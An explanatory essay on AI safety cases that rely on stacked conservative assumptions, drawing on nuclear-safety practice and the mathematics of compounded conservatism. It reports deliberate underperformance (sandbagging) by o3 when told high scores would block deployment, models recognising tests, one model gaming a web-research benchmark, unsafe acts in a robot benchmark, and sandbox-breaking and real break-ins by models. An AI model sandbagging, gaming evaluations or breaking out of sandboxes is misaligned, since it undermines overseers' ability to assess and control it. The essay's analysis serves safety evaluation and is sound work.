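# Safety cases for AI systems built on stacked conservative assumptions

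## What a safety case is and what makes an assumption conservative

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms write them for their regulators, and since 2024 researchers have proposed them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The people who write a safety case rarely know the true risk, so they often make pessimistic assumptions about several things they are unsure of and then claim that the real risk cannot exceed the figure they arrive at. Nuclear engineers, who have reasoned this way for decades, have found that it can understate the risk as well as overstate it.

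### Claim, argument, evidence

A developer who wants to show that an AI system is safe needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links them, according to *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a February 2025 post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The argument distinguishes a safety case from a collection of test results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the claim has to concern outcomes, not just whether the developer followed good practice, and that reviewers should treat the system as unsafe until the case persuades them otherwise. A case also needs a scope, the conditions under which its claim holds.

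The same paper sketches a safety case for an imaginary language model with a trillion parameters. Anyone with a free online account can use the model, and a second AI flags suspected misuse to staff. The claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because experts have named the capabilities such harm would require and the model falls short of each one. The evidence is a set of capability tests, a record of the expert consultation, a report from outside red-teamers (people who try to make the model misbehave), and a forecast of how much the model will improve after release.

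The tests in that list show only that the model failed certain tasks. Those failures support a probability of one in ten million per year only if the experts picked the right capabilities and a model that fails the tests would also fail at the real thing. Buhl and colleagues say they do not claim such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems, but it does show which assumptions the number depends on.

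AI developers have safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A safety case, by contrast, concerns one system. A developer can use the framework's thresholds in a safety case, but must then explain why a model below them is safe enough to release.

### The main kinds of AI safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorts the available arguments into four kinds, and both Buhl's group and AISI adopted its vocabulary.

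- An inability argument holds that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, which developers try to show with safe stand-in tests called proxy tasks.
- A control argument holds that safeguards, such as monitoring, would stop the model or its users from causing the harm.
- A trustworthiness argument grants that the model could cause the harm and holds that it would not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
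- A deference argument rests on the word of other AI systems, once those have earned at least as much credibility as human decision-makers.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models grew more powerful. Buhl and colleagues agreed that developers would start with inability arguments, and that these would no longer work once a model crossed a dangerous capability threshold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses a different classification, which includes comparative arguments. In these, a developer shows that a system is no worse than some baseline, as when a maker of self-driving cars claims to match a human driver.

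How safe an AI system must be is still an open question. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a deployment period as an example of an acceptable limit, where catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths. The sketch with the trillion-parameter model uses one in ten million per year. Both limits are illustrations, but if the deployment period is a year, the second is 10,000 times stricter, so a developer could easily meet the first and still fall far short of the second.

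### From nuclear power to frontier AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases in the UK to 1965, in the nuclear industry. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow every rule without examining its system as a whole. Safety cases then spread to defence, aerospace, rail and autonomous vehicles. Most practitioners think they work, but there is little hard evidence that they do, and critics have long complained that they can give false assurance.

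Safety cases moved into frontier AI in less than a year. Clymer's group published in March 2024. In August, AISI announced a programme of safety case "sketches", best guesses at what a case for a future model would look like, and noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both written something like a safety case into their plans for high-capability models. Buhl's paper followed in October, and in November AISI issued a template for inability arguments, which it called a proof of concept. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* also describes using fault tree analysis, a technique adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, to map the ways an autonomous system could go wrong.

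In August 2024, AISI judged that capability tests were enough to make a safety argument for the models of the time, which lacked the abilities needed for an outcome such as an irreversible loss of human control. In February 2025, its staff wrote that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In safety engineering, a safety case begins with the design and ends with decommissioning. AI researchers mostly start theirs once the model exists, and argue that it is safe because testing found nothing bad. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the fact that test planes did not crash is only a small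 part of the reason. If they are right, this also matters for conservatism, because a developer who starts after training has little besides test results and assumptions to build with, and so has to rely more on the assumptions.

### Conservative assumptions, optimisms and best estimates

In the Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide that UK nuclear operators wrote for their own safety engineers, a conservative assumption is one that an analyst expects to push the estimated risk above the best estimate. In the guide's example, an analyst assesses a worker's radiation dose in an accident at 60 millisieverts (mSv), while the best estimate is 15 mSv. An optimism would put the dose below the best estimate, at 10 mSv, say.

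All of this hangs on the best estimate, the value an analyst thinks most representative, with no deliberate bias. The guide concedes that the phrase is ambiguous. It might mean the mean, the median (the value with half the probability on either side) or the mode (the single likeliest value). The difference can be large. Suppose that 15 mSv is the median of a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail which the guide expects to turn up in dose assessments, and that 60 mSv is its 95th percentile. The distribution is invented, but the rest is arithmetic:

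\[
\sigma = \frac{\ln(60/15)}{1.645} \approx 0.84, \qquad \text{mean} = 15\,e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 21, \qquad \text{mode} = 15\,e^{-\sigma^2} \approx 7.
\]

The same state of knowledge gives a "best estimate" of 7, 15 or 21 mSv, depending on which average the analyst uses. The guide recommends the mean because it accounts for the tail of the distribution and rises as uncertainty grows. By that standard, an analyst who reports the median of a skewed quantity is already being optimistic.

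A conservative value differs from a worst case, which implies that nothing credible is worse. The guide describes 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste with a mean activity of 0.3 gigabecquerels, a 99th percentile of 3.4 and a recorded maximum of 29. Using that maximum as the worst case means assuming about a hundred times the average, and the next consignment might still exceed it.

The guide also distinguishes over-conservatism, where the allowance exceeds what the uncertainty requires, from under-conservatism, where the allowance is too small. In an example of over-conservatism, engineers at one site overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep people out whenever fuel was present. When they tested it, the door opened anyway. The interlock was working, but the fuel gave off too little radiation to trip it. The guide's example of under-conservatism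 is an author who learned of two fires at a facility in ten years, argued that the operators had since dealt with the causes, and entered a fire frequency of one in 10,000 per year. That is 2,000 times below the observed rate, and unless the remedies were extraordinary, it looks more like plain optimism.

AI safety cases also contain conservative and optimistic assumptions, under other names. The control argument described by Clymer and colleagues assumes that some models and users will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. This is conservative because many would not. A safety case can also be too optimistic about elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Users may later add scaffolding, extra software that helps the model carry out tasks, and a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding first. Treating the red team's top score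 as the model's ceiling therefore errs on the unsafe side.

Some assumptions are conservative for one question but not for another. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues have the developer allow for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding. This is a conservative description of the model on release day, but it is close to a best estimate of the model users will have eleven months later. If progress is faster than expected, it will be optimistic for that later model.

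### Why analysts choose conservative values

The Safety Directors Forum's guide gives uncertainty and convenience as two reasons for being conservative. Uncertainty arises, for example, when the activity of a radioactive liquid varies from batch to batch. An analyst who uses the average may report a dose just under a limit when there is a significant chance of exceeding it, so the analyst uses a higher value to allow for the variation. For convenience, an analyst with a collection of sealed radioactive sources may treat every one as though it were the strongest, because one calculation is less work than many. The guide recommends this, provided that it does not impose needless precautions on the weaker sources.

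Both kinds of assumption appear in a safety case as a number higher than it might have been. Readers need to know which kind they are looking at, because only an assumption made for convenience reliably leaves a margin. The analyst of the sealed sources could do the longer calculation and use a lower number, but the true value for the liquid may be as high as the one assumed. Similarly, an AI developer who assumes that every user is a skilled attacker, merely to avoid sorting users into groups, has a margin. There may be no margin when a developer adds a buffer because nobody knows how much ability the testers failed to elicit.

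The distinction matters when new evidence is unfavourable. The guide describes safety cases in which people cited the same conservatism in answer to one unexpected observation after another, until it was used up and the overall argument had become under-conservative or even optimistic. People who write safety cases often don't say why they chose a conservative value, or even that they chose one. Under the UK's nuclear safety principles, they should identify areas of optimism and uncertainty as well as the strengths of the case, and the guide endorses this rule.

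### Bounds, estimates and margins

Conservative assumptions do their work inside a bounding analysis: an argument that the true risk is no worse than a deliberately pessimistic case, and that even the pessimistic case is acceptable. In symbols,

\[
R_{\text{true}} \le R_{\text{bound}} \le R_{\text{acceptable}}.
\]

Arguing from conservative assumptions is appealing because nobody has to know the true risk. The analyst can check the inequality on the right by calculation, but the one on the left depends on the assumptions being as pessimistic as they look.

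The alternative is a risk-informed estimate of how likely failure is, which uses best estimates and gives their uncertainty. Nuclear practice uses both approaches. Design basis analysis, which examines the faults a plant must be designed to withstand, requires conservatism, while probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates the overall risk, should normally use best estimates.

A bounding analysis and a risk-informed estimate can give different answers to the same problem. The guide uses 20 mSv to a worker as an example of a threshold that matters for an accident analysis. A conservative dose of 60 mSv is above it, so the bounding analysis fails. The true dose may still be low enough, but this set of assumptions cannot show that it is. The best estimate of 15 mSv is below the threshold, but under the invented distribution above, the chance of exceeding 20 mSv is about 37%. A risk-informed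 estimate would report that chance, and someone would then have to decide whether it is tolerable.

Both approaches compare the system with a limit. The failure threshold is the level of load, capability or stress at which serious harm becomes possible, and the margin is the distance between that level and the system's current level. Conservative assumptions make the margin appear smaller than its best estimate, so the guide advises reducing unquantified conservatism to demonstrate a larger, quantified margin. For an AI model, the failure threshold is a level of capability. The capability threshold in a developer's policy is a chosen level, which may differ from the failure threshold and could be higher than it.

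How much margin is enough depends on what happens past the limit. A building will probably degrade gradually in an earthquake slightly stronger than the one it was designed for, but a tsunami slightly higher than the sea wall can be a catastrophe. Engineers call a limit like the sea wall's a cliff edge, because a small change in conditions past that point makes the outcome much worse. The guide warns that novel technology requires particular care about cliff edges.

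How much an argument built this way is worth depends on the answers to three questions. The first is how stacking, the use of several conservative assumptions in one argument, affects the argument's strength. The second is whether a bound makes a stronger case than an estimated margin with its uncertainty stated. The third is what a developer should do when nobody knows where the failure threshold lies.

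## How a bounding argument about a model's capabilities is built

A developer who argues that a model is incapable of some harm makes a conservative assumption at nearly every step between the harm and the test score. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which AISI issued in November 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote out the steps for cyberattacks. Developers were already calling models safe because the models did badly in tests, and Goemans and colleagues wanted to make that reasoning explicit. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety cases of this sort often rest on two premises: that a model that does not show a capability in tests probably cannot do harm with it, and that testers will see precursors of a dangerous capability before the capability itself arrives.

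### From a claim about harm to a test score

The template's top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk once released. Goemans and colleagues state it without a number because they think nobody can yet check a frontier model reliably against a numerical risk limit. They then divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Testers cannot write tasks for an attack nobody has thought of, so this part of the argument relies on the developer's promise to watch for novel attacks after release and to revise the case, or take the model offline, if one appears. But the damage might come faster than the monitors can respond, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its own product.

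For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to try to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The AI model is a concern if it can raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

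Testers can't try this on a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player searches a prepared computer system for a hidden string of text. One set of challenges covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. Testers choose a pass mark for each set by measuring or estimating how non-experts and apprentices would score with only a search engine.

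The testers next choose the evaluation settings. They can have the model work alone or with a person who gives hints, or they can run an uplift study, in which people attempt the tasks with the model's help. One setting may not be enough, since an attacker with some skill could build an agent around the model that does better than the attacker would by chatting with it.

If the model scores below the pass mark in every setting, the developer reasons back up the chain. The model cannot do the proxy tasks, so it cannot turn a non-expert into an apprentice. Since that was the easiest route to serious harm, the harder routes are probably closed too. The whole chain depends on one inference:

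\[
(\text{able to cause the harm} \Rightarrow \text{passes the test}) \;\text{ therefore }\; (\text{fails the test} \Rightarrow \text{unable to cause the harm}).
\]

Suppose testers record a score \(s\), add an allowance \(a\) for whatever users may later get out of the model, and show that the total is below a pass mark \(t\), so that \(s + a < t\). They need to establish that \(s + g < c\), where \(g\) is the gain that users really achieve and \(c\) is the score of a model at the failure threshold. The first inequality guarantees the second if \(a \ge g\) and \(t \le c\). These two conditions are claims about the world, and conservative choices (a larger \(a\) or a lower \(t\)) make them easier to believe. The developer chooses \(a\) and \(t\), but nobody observes \(g\) or \(c\) before release.

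### Easier tasks and lower pass marks

Goemans and colleagues propose that developers evaluate at least the easiest risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. This is conservative if a model too weak to help a novice is also too weak to help anyone else do something worse, but that may not be true. An expert can spot a model's mistakes and knows what to ask next, while a novice often can't do either, so a model that is useless to the non-expert in the example could still be valuable to a professional. Evaluating only the easiest risk model would then underestimate the risk from professionals.

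Proxy tasks are conservative when they are easier than the real activity. A capture-the-flag challenge has a prepared target and a definite answer, so a model that fails it should do worse against a live network with people defending it. But the bound holds only if the harm also requires the skill that the task measures. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real organisations. According to *It was in the system card*, a blog post that relays the disclosure, the models got in through weak passwords, endpoints that required no login, an exposed debug page and SQL injection, a long-known way to insert commands into a database query. Anthropic stated that the models had not found or exploited any complex vulnerabilities. A developer who had bounded the risk by showing that a model could not discover subtle new flaws would have tested for a skill that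 these break-ins did not require.

Goemans and colleagues note that a developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly. Scores on separate tasks may also fail to show what the model can do when it combines the skills. Using more tests does not always help. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case that takes an inability argument from Google DeepMind. It lists as a weakness that two of the case's claims rest on the same proxy method, so both lose their support if that method is misleading.

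A low pass mark is meant to be reached while the model is still short of the dangerous level, so it errs on the safe side only if the developer knows roughly which score corresponds to danger. Testers estimate that score from human baselines. Volunteers in a study may not try as hard as a criminal would, so apprentices who could have scored 60% might score only 40%. The pass mark would then be too low, which does no harm to the bound. But if experts estimate the baseline and think apprentices are better than they are, the mark will be too high, and a model could give a non-expert an apprentice's abilities without reaching it.

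Goemans and colleagues also recommend a low pass mark in case attackers find better ways of prompting the model and keep them secret, and again in case a state has private data to train the model on. Suppose danger starts at a score of 70 and the developer sets the pass mark at 60. The 10-point margin is enough if secret prompting adds 8 points to the model's score, or if private data does, but not if both do. The figures are invented, but relying on one margin for both problems is the mistake that the Safety Directors Forum's guide found in nuclear safety cases, where people cited the same conservatism against one surprise after another.

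### Elicitation, safeguards and later improvement

How much effort testers need to put into drawing out a model's capabilities depends on the attacker in the risk model. For unskilled attackers, Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort. For the most capable, testers should refine their prompts, give the model tools and scaffolding, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on worked examples. Ideally, they should continue until no known method is likely to produce a large gain. The score is conservative if testers get at least as much out of the model as any attacker within the scope of the case. It becomes optimistic if an attacker gets more, as a state might by fine-tuning the model on better examples from its own unpublished database of vulnerabilities.

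According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The document therefore describes most AI risk evaluations as "conservatively biased", although a safety engineer would use "conservative" for an estimate that errs towards overstating risk.

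Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal in a test can look like inability. Testers therefore use "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several helpful-only versions as well as the final one. The company compiled the scores of every version it tested and often reported the best. This is conservative because users get only one version. It errs on the safe side as long as at least one helpful-only version is as capable as the released model, which may not be true if they are all early snapshots that missed the last part of training.

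A bounding argument also has to allow for changes after release. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for further training that uses over 10% of the original training compute, plus a year's progress in prompting and scaffolding, and must write a new safety case once the model has used up these allowances. The allowances are conservative as long as progress stays within them and someone checks that it does. Google DeepMind's 2025 case that its models were incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing goals of their own, was less definite about how long it would remain valid. It was expected to hold into the near future, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The external reviewers could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was only research. *Understanding as an Explicit and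 Assessable Component* lists as a serious open objection that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a deployed model an ability to act stealthily that the tested model lacked.

### Models that recognise a test

Strong elicitation assumes that the model is trying to do well. Goemans and colleagues allow for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test, but in 2024 they called it hypothetical and thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. To sandbag, a model needs some idea that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

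In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported results from an experimental OpenAI training run. The share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% by the end. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk about Apollo's work, attributes these figures to a bigger model than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of that year, but *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published by OpenAI, attributes them to o3's own training. The training at that stage was for capability and contained no alignment exercises, so nobody had taught the model to look out for such tests.

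The figure is less direct evidence against a bound on capability than it may seem, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that this kind of awareness stayed at zero on capability tests throughout the run. A broader habit, reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored, did grow in both kinds of test. More direct evidence comes from a test in which they told the model that scoring above a certain level would block its deployment. It deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples late in the capability training and in 10.8% with the released o3. The model usually did not underperform even when the testers gave it a reason to, but a bound that assumes full effort has to allow for the roughly one in ten samples in which the released model did.

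It is less clear whether suspicion changes what models do. Hobbhahn reports that in the joint work with OpenAI, covert behaviour increased when researchers deleted the test-aware passages from the model's reasoning and decreased when they inserted some. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the wider evidence mixed. One group found that voiced awareness had little effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight models, while another found that it made one model refuse harmful requests more often. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the rest. One model in the benchmark reasoned that the right answer in a simulated test might be to refuse, but it poured the liquid anyway.

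A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its capability score. In March 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour in BrowseComp, a test of web research. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts that the model guessed which benchmark it was facing and used the ability under test to bypass it. Inflating a score in this way does not weaken an upper bound. The score can become an optimistic assumption only if a model suspects a test and does worse. Most of the experiments so far measure how well models behave when they are suspicious, rather than how hard they try.

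Newer models more often voice suspicion that they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did so more than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Longer training may be part of the cause. Researchers at AISI and Goodfire, an AI research company, compared two versions of an open model that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026), a follow-up to that work, reports that voiced awareness of being tested roughly doubled between the two versions.

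The figures include only cases where a model writes that it suspects a test, and nobody knows how often a model suspects one without mentioning it. Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on fine-tuning as a safeguard, because they think a model trained on correct answers could not keep hiding an ability unless it had become much more capable very suddenly. They admit that fine-tuning can also fail, for instance when the worked examples do not suit the model. Developers might also choose tests that are harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that measures how easily models can tell a given benchmark from ordinary use.

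### Do proxy tests overstate real-world help?

Much of the confidence in inability arguments comes from a belief that tests are easier than real tasks, and that a model's score therefore overstates the help it could give. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence in biology, where AI models had been outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. The study placed 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks. They worked alone, without instruction, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly gave 77 of them access to both the internet and the best models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers off, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone.

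Four of the 77 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, against five of the 76 (6.6%). Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results for all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half, though some benefit is more likely than none. People with access to the models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

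The belief is correct for these novices and these models. Someone who assumed that a model with expert-level test scores would give expert-level help would have considerably overestimated the effect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, uses benchmark results as upper bounds for similar reasons.

The trial is much weaker as a bound in its own right. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence, so the lack of a significant difference rules out little. Elicitation was also weak. Participants had four hours of training in the use of AI models, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis, and the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences that a novice could not correct. A determined attacker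 with some training might do better, as might anyone with a newer model or software built for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues say that the results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk. A developer who wanted to use 2.62 as an upper limit would need to add an allowance for each of these factors, none of which the trial measured.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. The success rates in both groups are therefore a poor guide to how many novices would manage the whole job, but we can't tell from this whether the models would help more or less with the parts left out.

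### When models pass the proxy tasks

An inability argument assumes that every dangerous model would pass a given test. If so, a model that fails is safe, but a model that passes may be dangerous or harmless. An easy proxy task makes failure more reassuring, but many harmless models will also pass it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test, that 99% of dangerous models would pass, and that 80% of harmless ones would pass too because the tasks are easy. A failure cuts the chance of danger from 20% to about 1%. A pass raises it only to 24%, so the developer learns almost nothing. The reassurance from a failure also depends on dangerous models rarely failing. If poor elicitation or sandbagging causes one in ten of them to fail, instead of one in a hundred, a failure leaves an 11% chance of danger.

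By February 2025, Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who works on evaluations, was predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", as Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported. His prediction was about right for cyber. Goemans and colleagues had named Cybench, a public collection of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, as a possible source of proxy tasks. On the 35 challenges that Anthropic uses, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%, while Opus 4.6 and its successor Mythos Preview scored 100%, according to *Section 3: Cyber*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the Opus 4.6 system card, quotes Anthropic as saying that it could no longer track progress with current cyber benchmarks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports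 that in 2026 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also reached the top of what AISI's own, harder tests could measure.

Anthropic met the problem in another field with Opus 4.6. It had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out a dangerous ability to automate AI research, and the model roughly reached them. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short of that ability, but it relied mainly on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long and complex work, along with a survey of employees. These may be good evidence, but they are best estimates by people who know the model well, so the conclusion is weaker than a bound.

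A developer can also draw whichever conclusion it likes from high scores. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. The model matched or beat human experts on three, and OpenAI noted that the fourth was close to saturation. The company judged that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices make known biological threats, but had not crossed that threshold. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that OpenAI never explained how it reached that judgement from the scores, or what result would have changed it.

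Evaluators are writing harder tests to keep up with models' capabilities. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, released a new set of offensive cyber tasks in June 2026. It also quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now saturate within months. Each increase in difficulty also weakens the claim that a dangerous model would pass, because the test moves closer to the real activity and may require more than an attacker needs. A model that fails to break into a well-defended network could still get into the many that have weak passwords.

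Developers can keep using an inability argument for a while by applying it to a harm that is harder to cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, treats the model as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, and relies on safeguards for those. The company claims inability only for novel weapons, on the grounds that the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept an earlier one, Mythos 5.1, below that level. Its evidence has shifted from a simple task that the model cannot do to flaws in otherwise good work, and someone has to judge whether an expert user could work around them.

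## How conservative values multiply when they are combined

An analyst who picks a cautious value for every input gets a result that is more cautious than any of them. The Safety Directors Forum's guide illustrates this with a worker's dose from an airborne release of radioactive material. The analyst estimates the dose by multiplying several uncertain quantities, including how much material is present, what fraction of it escapes, and what fraction of that the filters let through. If the analyst sets each of these three at ten times its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best-estimate dose.

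According to the guide, most safety case professionals would regard that dose as over-conservative. But the factor of 1,000 doesn't show how unlikely the dose is or how much lower a cautious estimate could be, because both depend on how uncertain the inputs are and whether their bad values tend to occur together.

### Where a stacked value falls

Risk analysts call this effect compounded conservatism, or "creeping safety". *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) considers a risk that is the product of several independent inputs. If an analyst sets every input at the same high percentile, the product lies at an even higher percentile. How much higher depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the chosen percentile. Bogen applied this to lognormal inputs, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution.

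Suppose there are \(n\) independent lognormal inputs, and the logarithm of each has standard deviation \(\sigma\). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the logarithm of the risk has standard deviation \(\sigma\sqrt{n}\). The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above its median. Setting every input at its 95th percentile therefore puts the logarithm of the risk \(1.645\,n\sigma\) above its median. Measured in its own standard deviations, that is

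\[
z = \frac{1.645\,n\sigma}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} = 1.645\sqrt{n}.
\]

If all \(n\) inputs are equally uncertain, the stacked value lies at percentile \(\Phi(1.645\sqrt{n})\), where \(\Phi(z)\) is the share of a standard normal distribution below \(z\). The percentile depends only on the number of inputs because \(\sigma\) cancels. If one input is much more uncertain than the others, it accounts for most of the product's uncertainty, and stacking moves the result only a little past the 95th percentile.

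The size of the overestimate depends on \(\sigma\), so it matters whether the guide's factor of ten is relative to the mean or the median. The guide prefers the mean as a best estimate, but the 95th percentile of a lognormal quantity is never more than about 3.9 times its mean. It can be ten times the median. If the factor is relative to the median, the stacked value is \(10^n\) times the median of the product, while the true 95th percentile is only \(10^{\sqrt{n}}\) times that median.

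| Inputs | Percentile of the stacked value | Stacked value (multiple of median) | True 95th percentile (multiple of median) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 10 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 99th | 100 | 26 | 3.9 times |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1,000 | 54 | 18.5 times |
| 5 | 99.99th | 100,000 | 172 | 580 times |

An analyst who wanted a dose estimate with a 5% chance of being too low ends up, after combining three conservative inputs, with one that has about a 0.2% chance of being too low. The stacked value is still a valid upper bound, but it could cause a facility to fail a safety limit when a properly calculated 95th percentile would have been well below that limit.

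Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, found the same pattern when he calculated the risk from an accident at a fictitious facility. Setting all the inputs at their upper bounds gave a value far above the 95th percentile of the result. He argues that the two often diverge faster than expert analysts would guess. In an earlier bulletin for the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which the guide summarises, he wrote that the stacked value can be orders of magnitude too high. This is consistent with the table, where the overestimate is more than one order of magnitude with three inputs and almost three with five.

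Jamali, like the guide, recommends using the mean for an uncertain input. The mean lies at the 76th percentile for one of the tenfold inputs above, and at the 89th for the product of three. The product of the three medians is the median of the product, but the mean dose in this example is 18.9 times higher. An analyst who uses medians throughout as best estimates is therefore combining optimistic values.

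All of this assumes lognormal inputs. The guide's appendix justifies the assumption partly by claiming that a product of normally distributed quantities is lognormal, which is wrong because such a product can be negative and a lognormal quantity cannot. A better justification is that the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution. Jamali also reports that his results were not sensitive to the distributions he used.

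### Inputs that go wrong together

Independence matters more than the shape of the distributions. If the logarithms of every pair of inputs have a correlation of \(\rho\), the formula becomes

\[
z = 1.645\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}.
\]

With three inputs and a correlation of 0.5, the stacked value falls from the 99.8th percentile to about the 97.8th. The 95th percentile is about 281 times the median, up from 54, and the factor of 1,000 is less than four times that. With a correlation of 1, the stacked value is exactly the 95th percentile, so the factor of 1,000 isn't excessive.

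Combining conservative values adds conservatism when the quantities are independent, because three unrelated quantities are unlikely to all be very bad at once. If a single cause drives all three, they will all be very bad about as often as any one of them is, and combining them adds no caution beyond what each value already contains. A safety case that relies on several conservative assumptions for extra confidence needs evidence that they would not all fail for the same reason.

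Correlation between inputs also weakens the protection that stacking gives against overconfident experts. Suppose an analyst uses three values as 95th percentiles, but they are really 80th percentiles. If the inputs are independent, stacking them still gives a result at about the 93rd percentile, so the mistake has little effect. If they are perfectly correlated, the result is at the 80th percentile, and the true risk has a one in five chance of exceeding the supposed bound.

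The US Environmental Protection Agency tells analysts who use probabilistic methods to discuss and account for any moderate to strong correlations between their inputs. Analysts who multiply point values can easily skip this step, because their calculation gives the same answer whatever the correlation.

### Two conservative inputs and the mean for the rest

If analysts cannot fully work out the uncertainties, Jamali's bulletin suggests using means for nearly all inputs and upper bounds for one or two. The Safety Directors Forum adapted this into a simple rule for calculations that multiply several inputs, in which typically two inputs are set at roughly the 95th percentile and the rest at their means. The Forum reasons that the calculation as a whole has to be conservative, but not every element of it does.

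The rule works well in some cases and badly in others. With five independent lognormal inputs whose 95th percentiles are each 3 times the median, it gives

\[
3^2 \times 1.25^3 \approx 18
\]

times the median of the product, where 1.25 is the ratio of each input's mean to its median. The true 95th percentile is about 12 times the median, and stacking all five inputs would have given 243. The rule overshoots by half, which is a tolerable price for not having to model the uncertainties.

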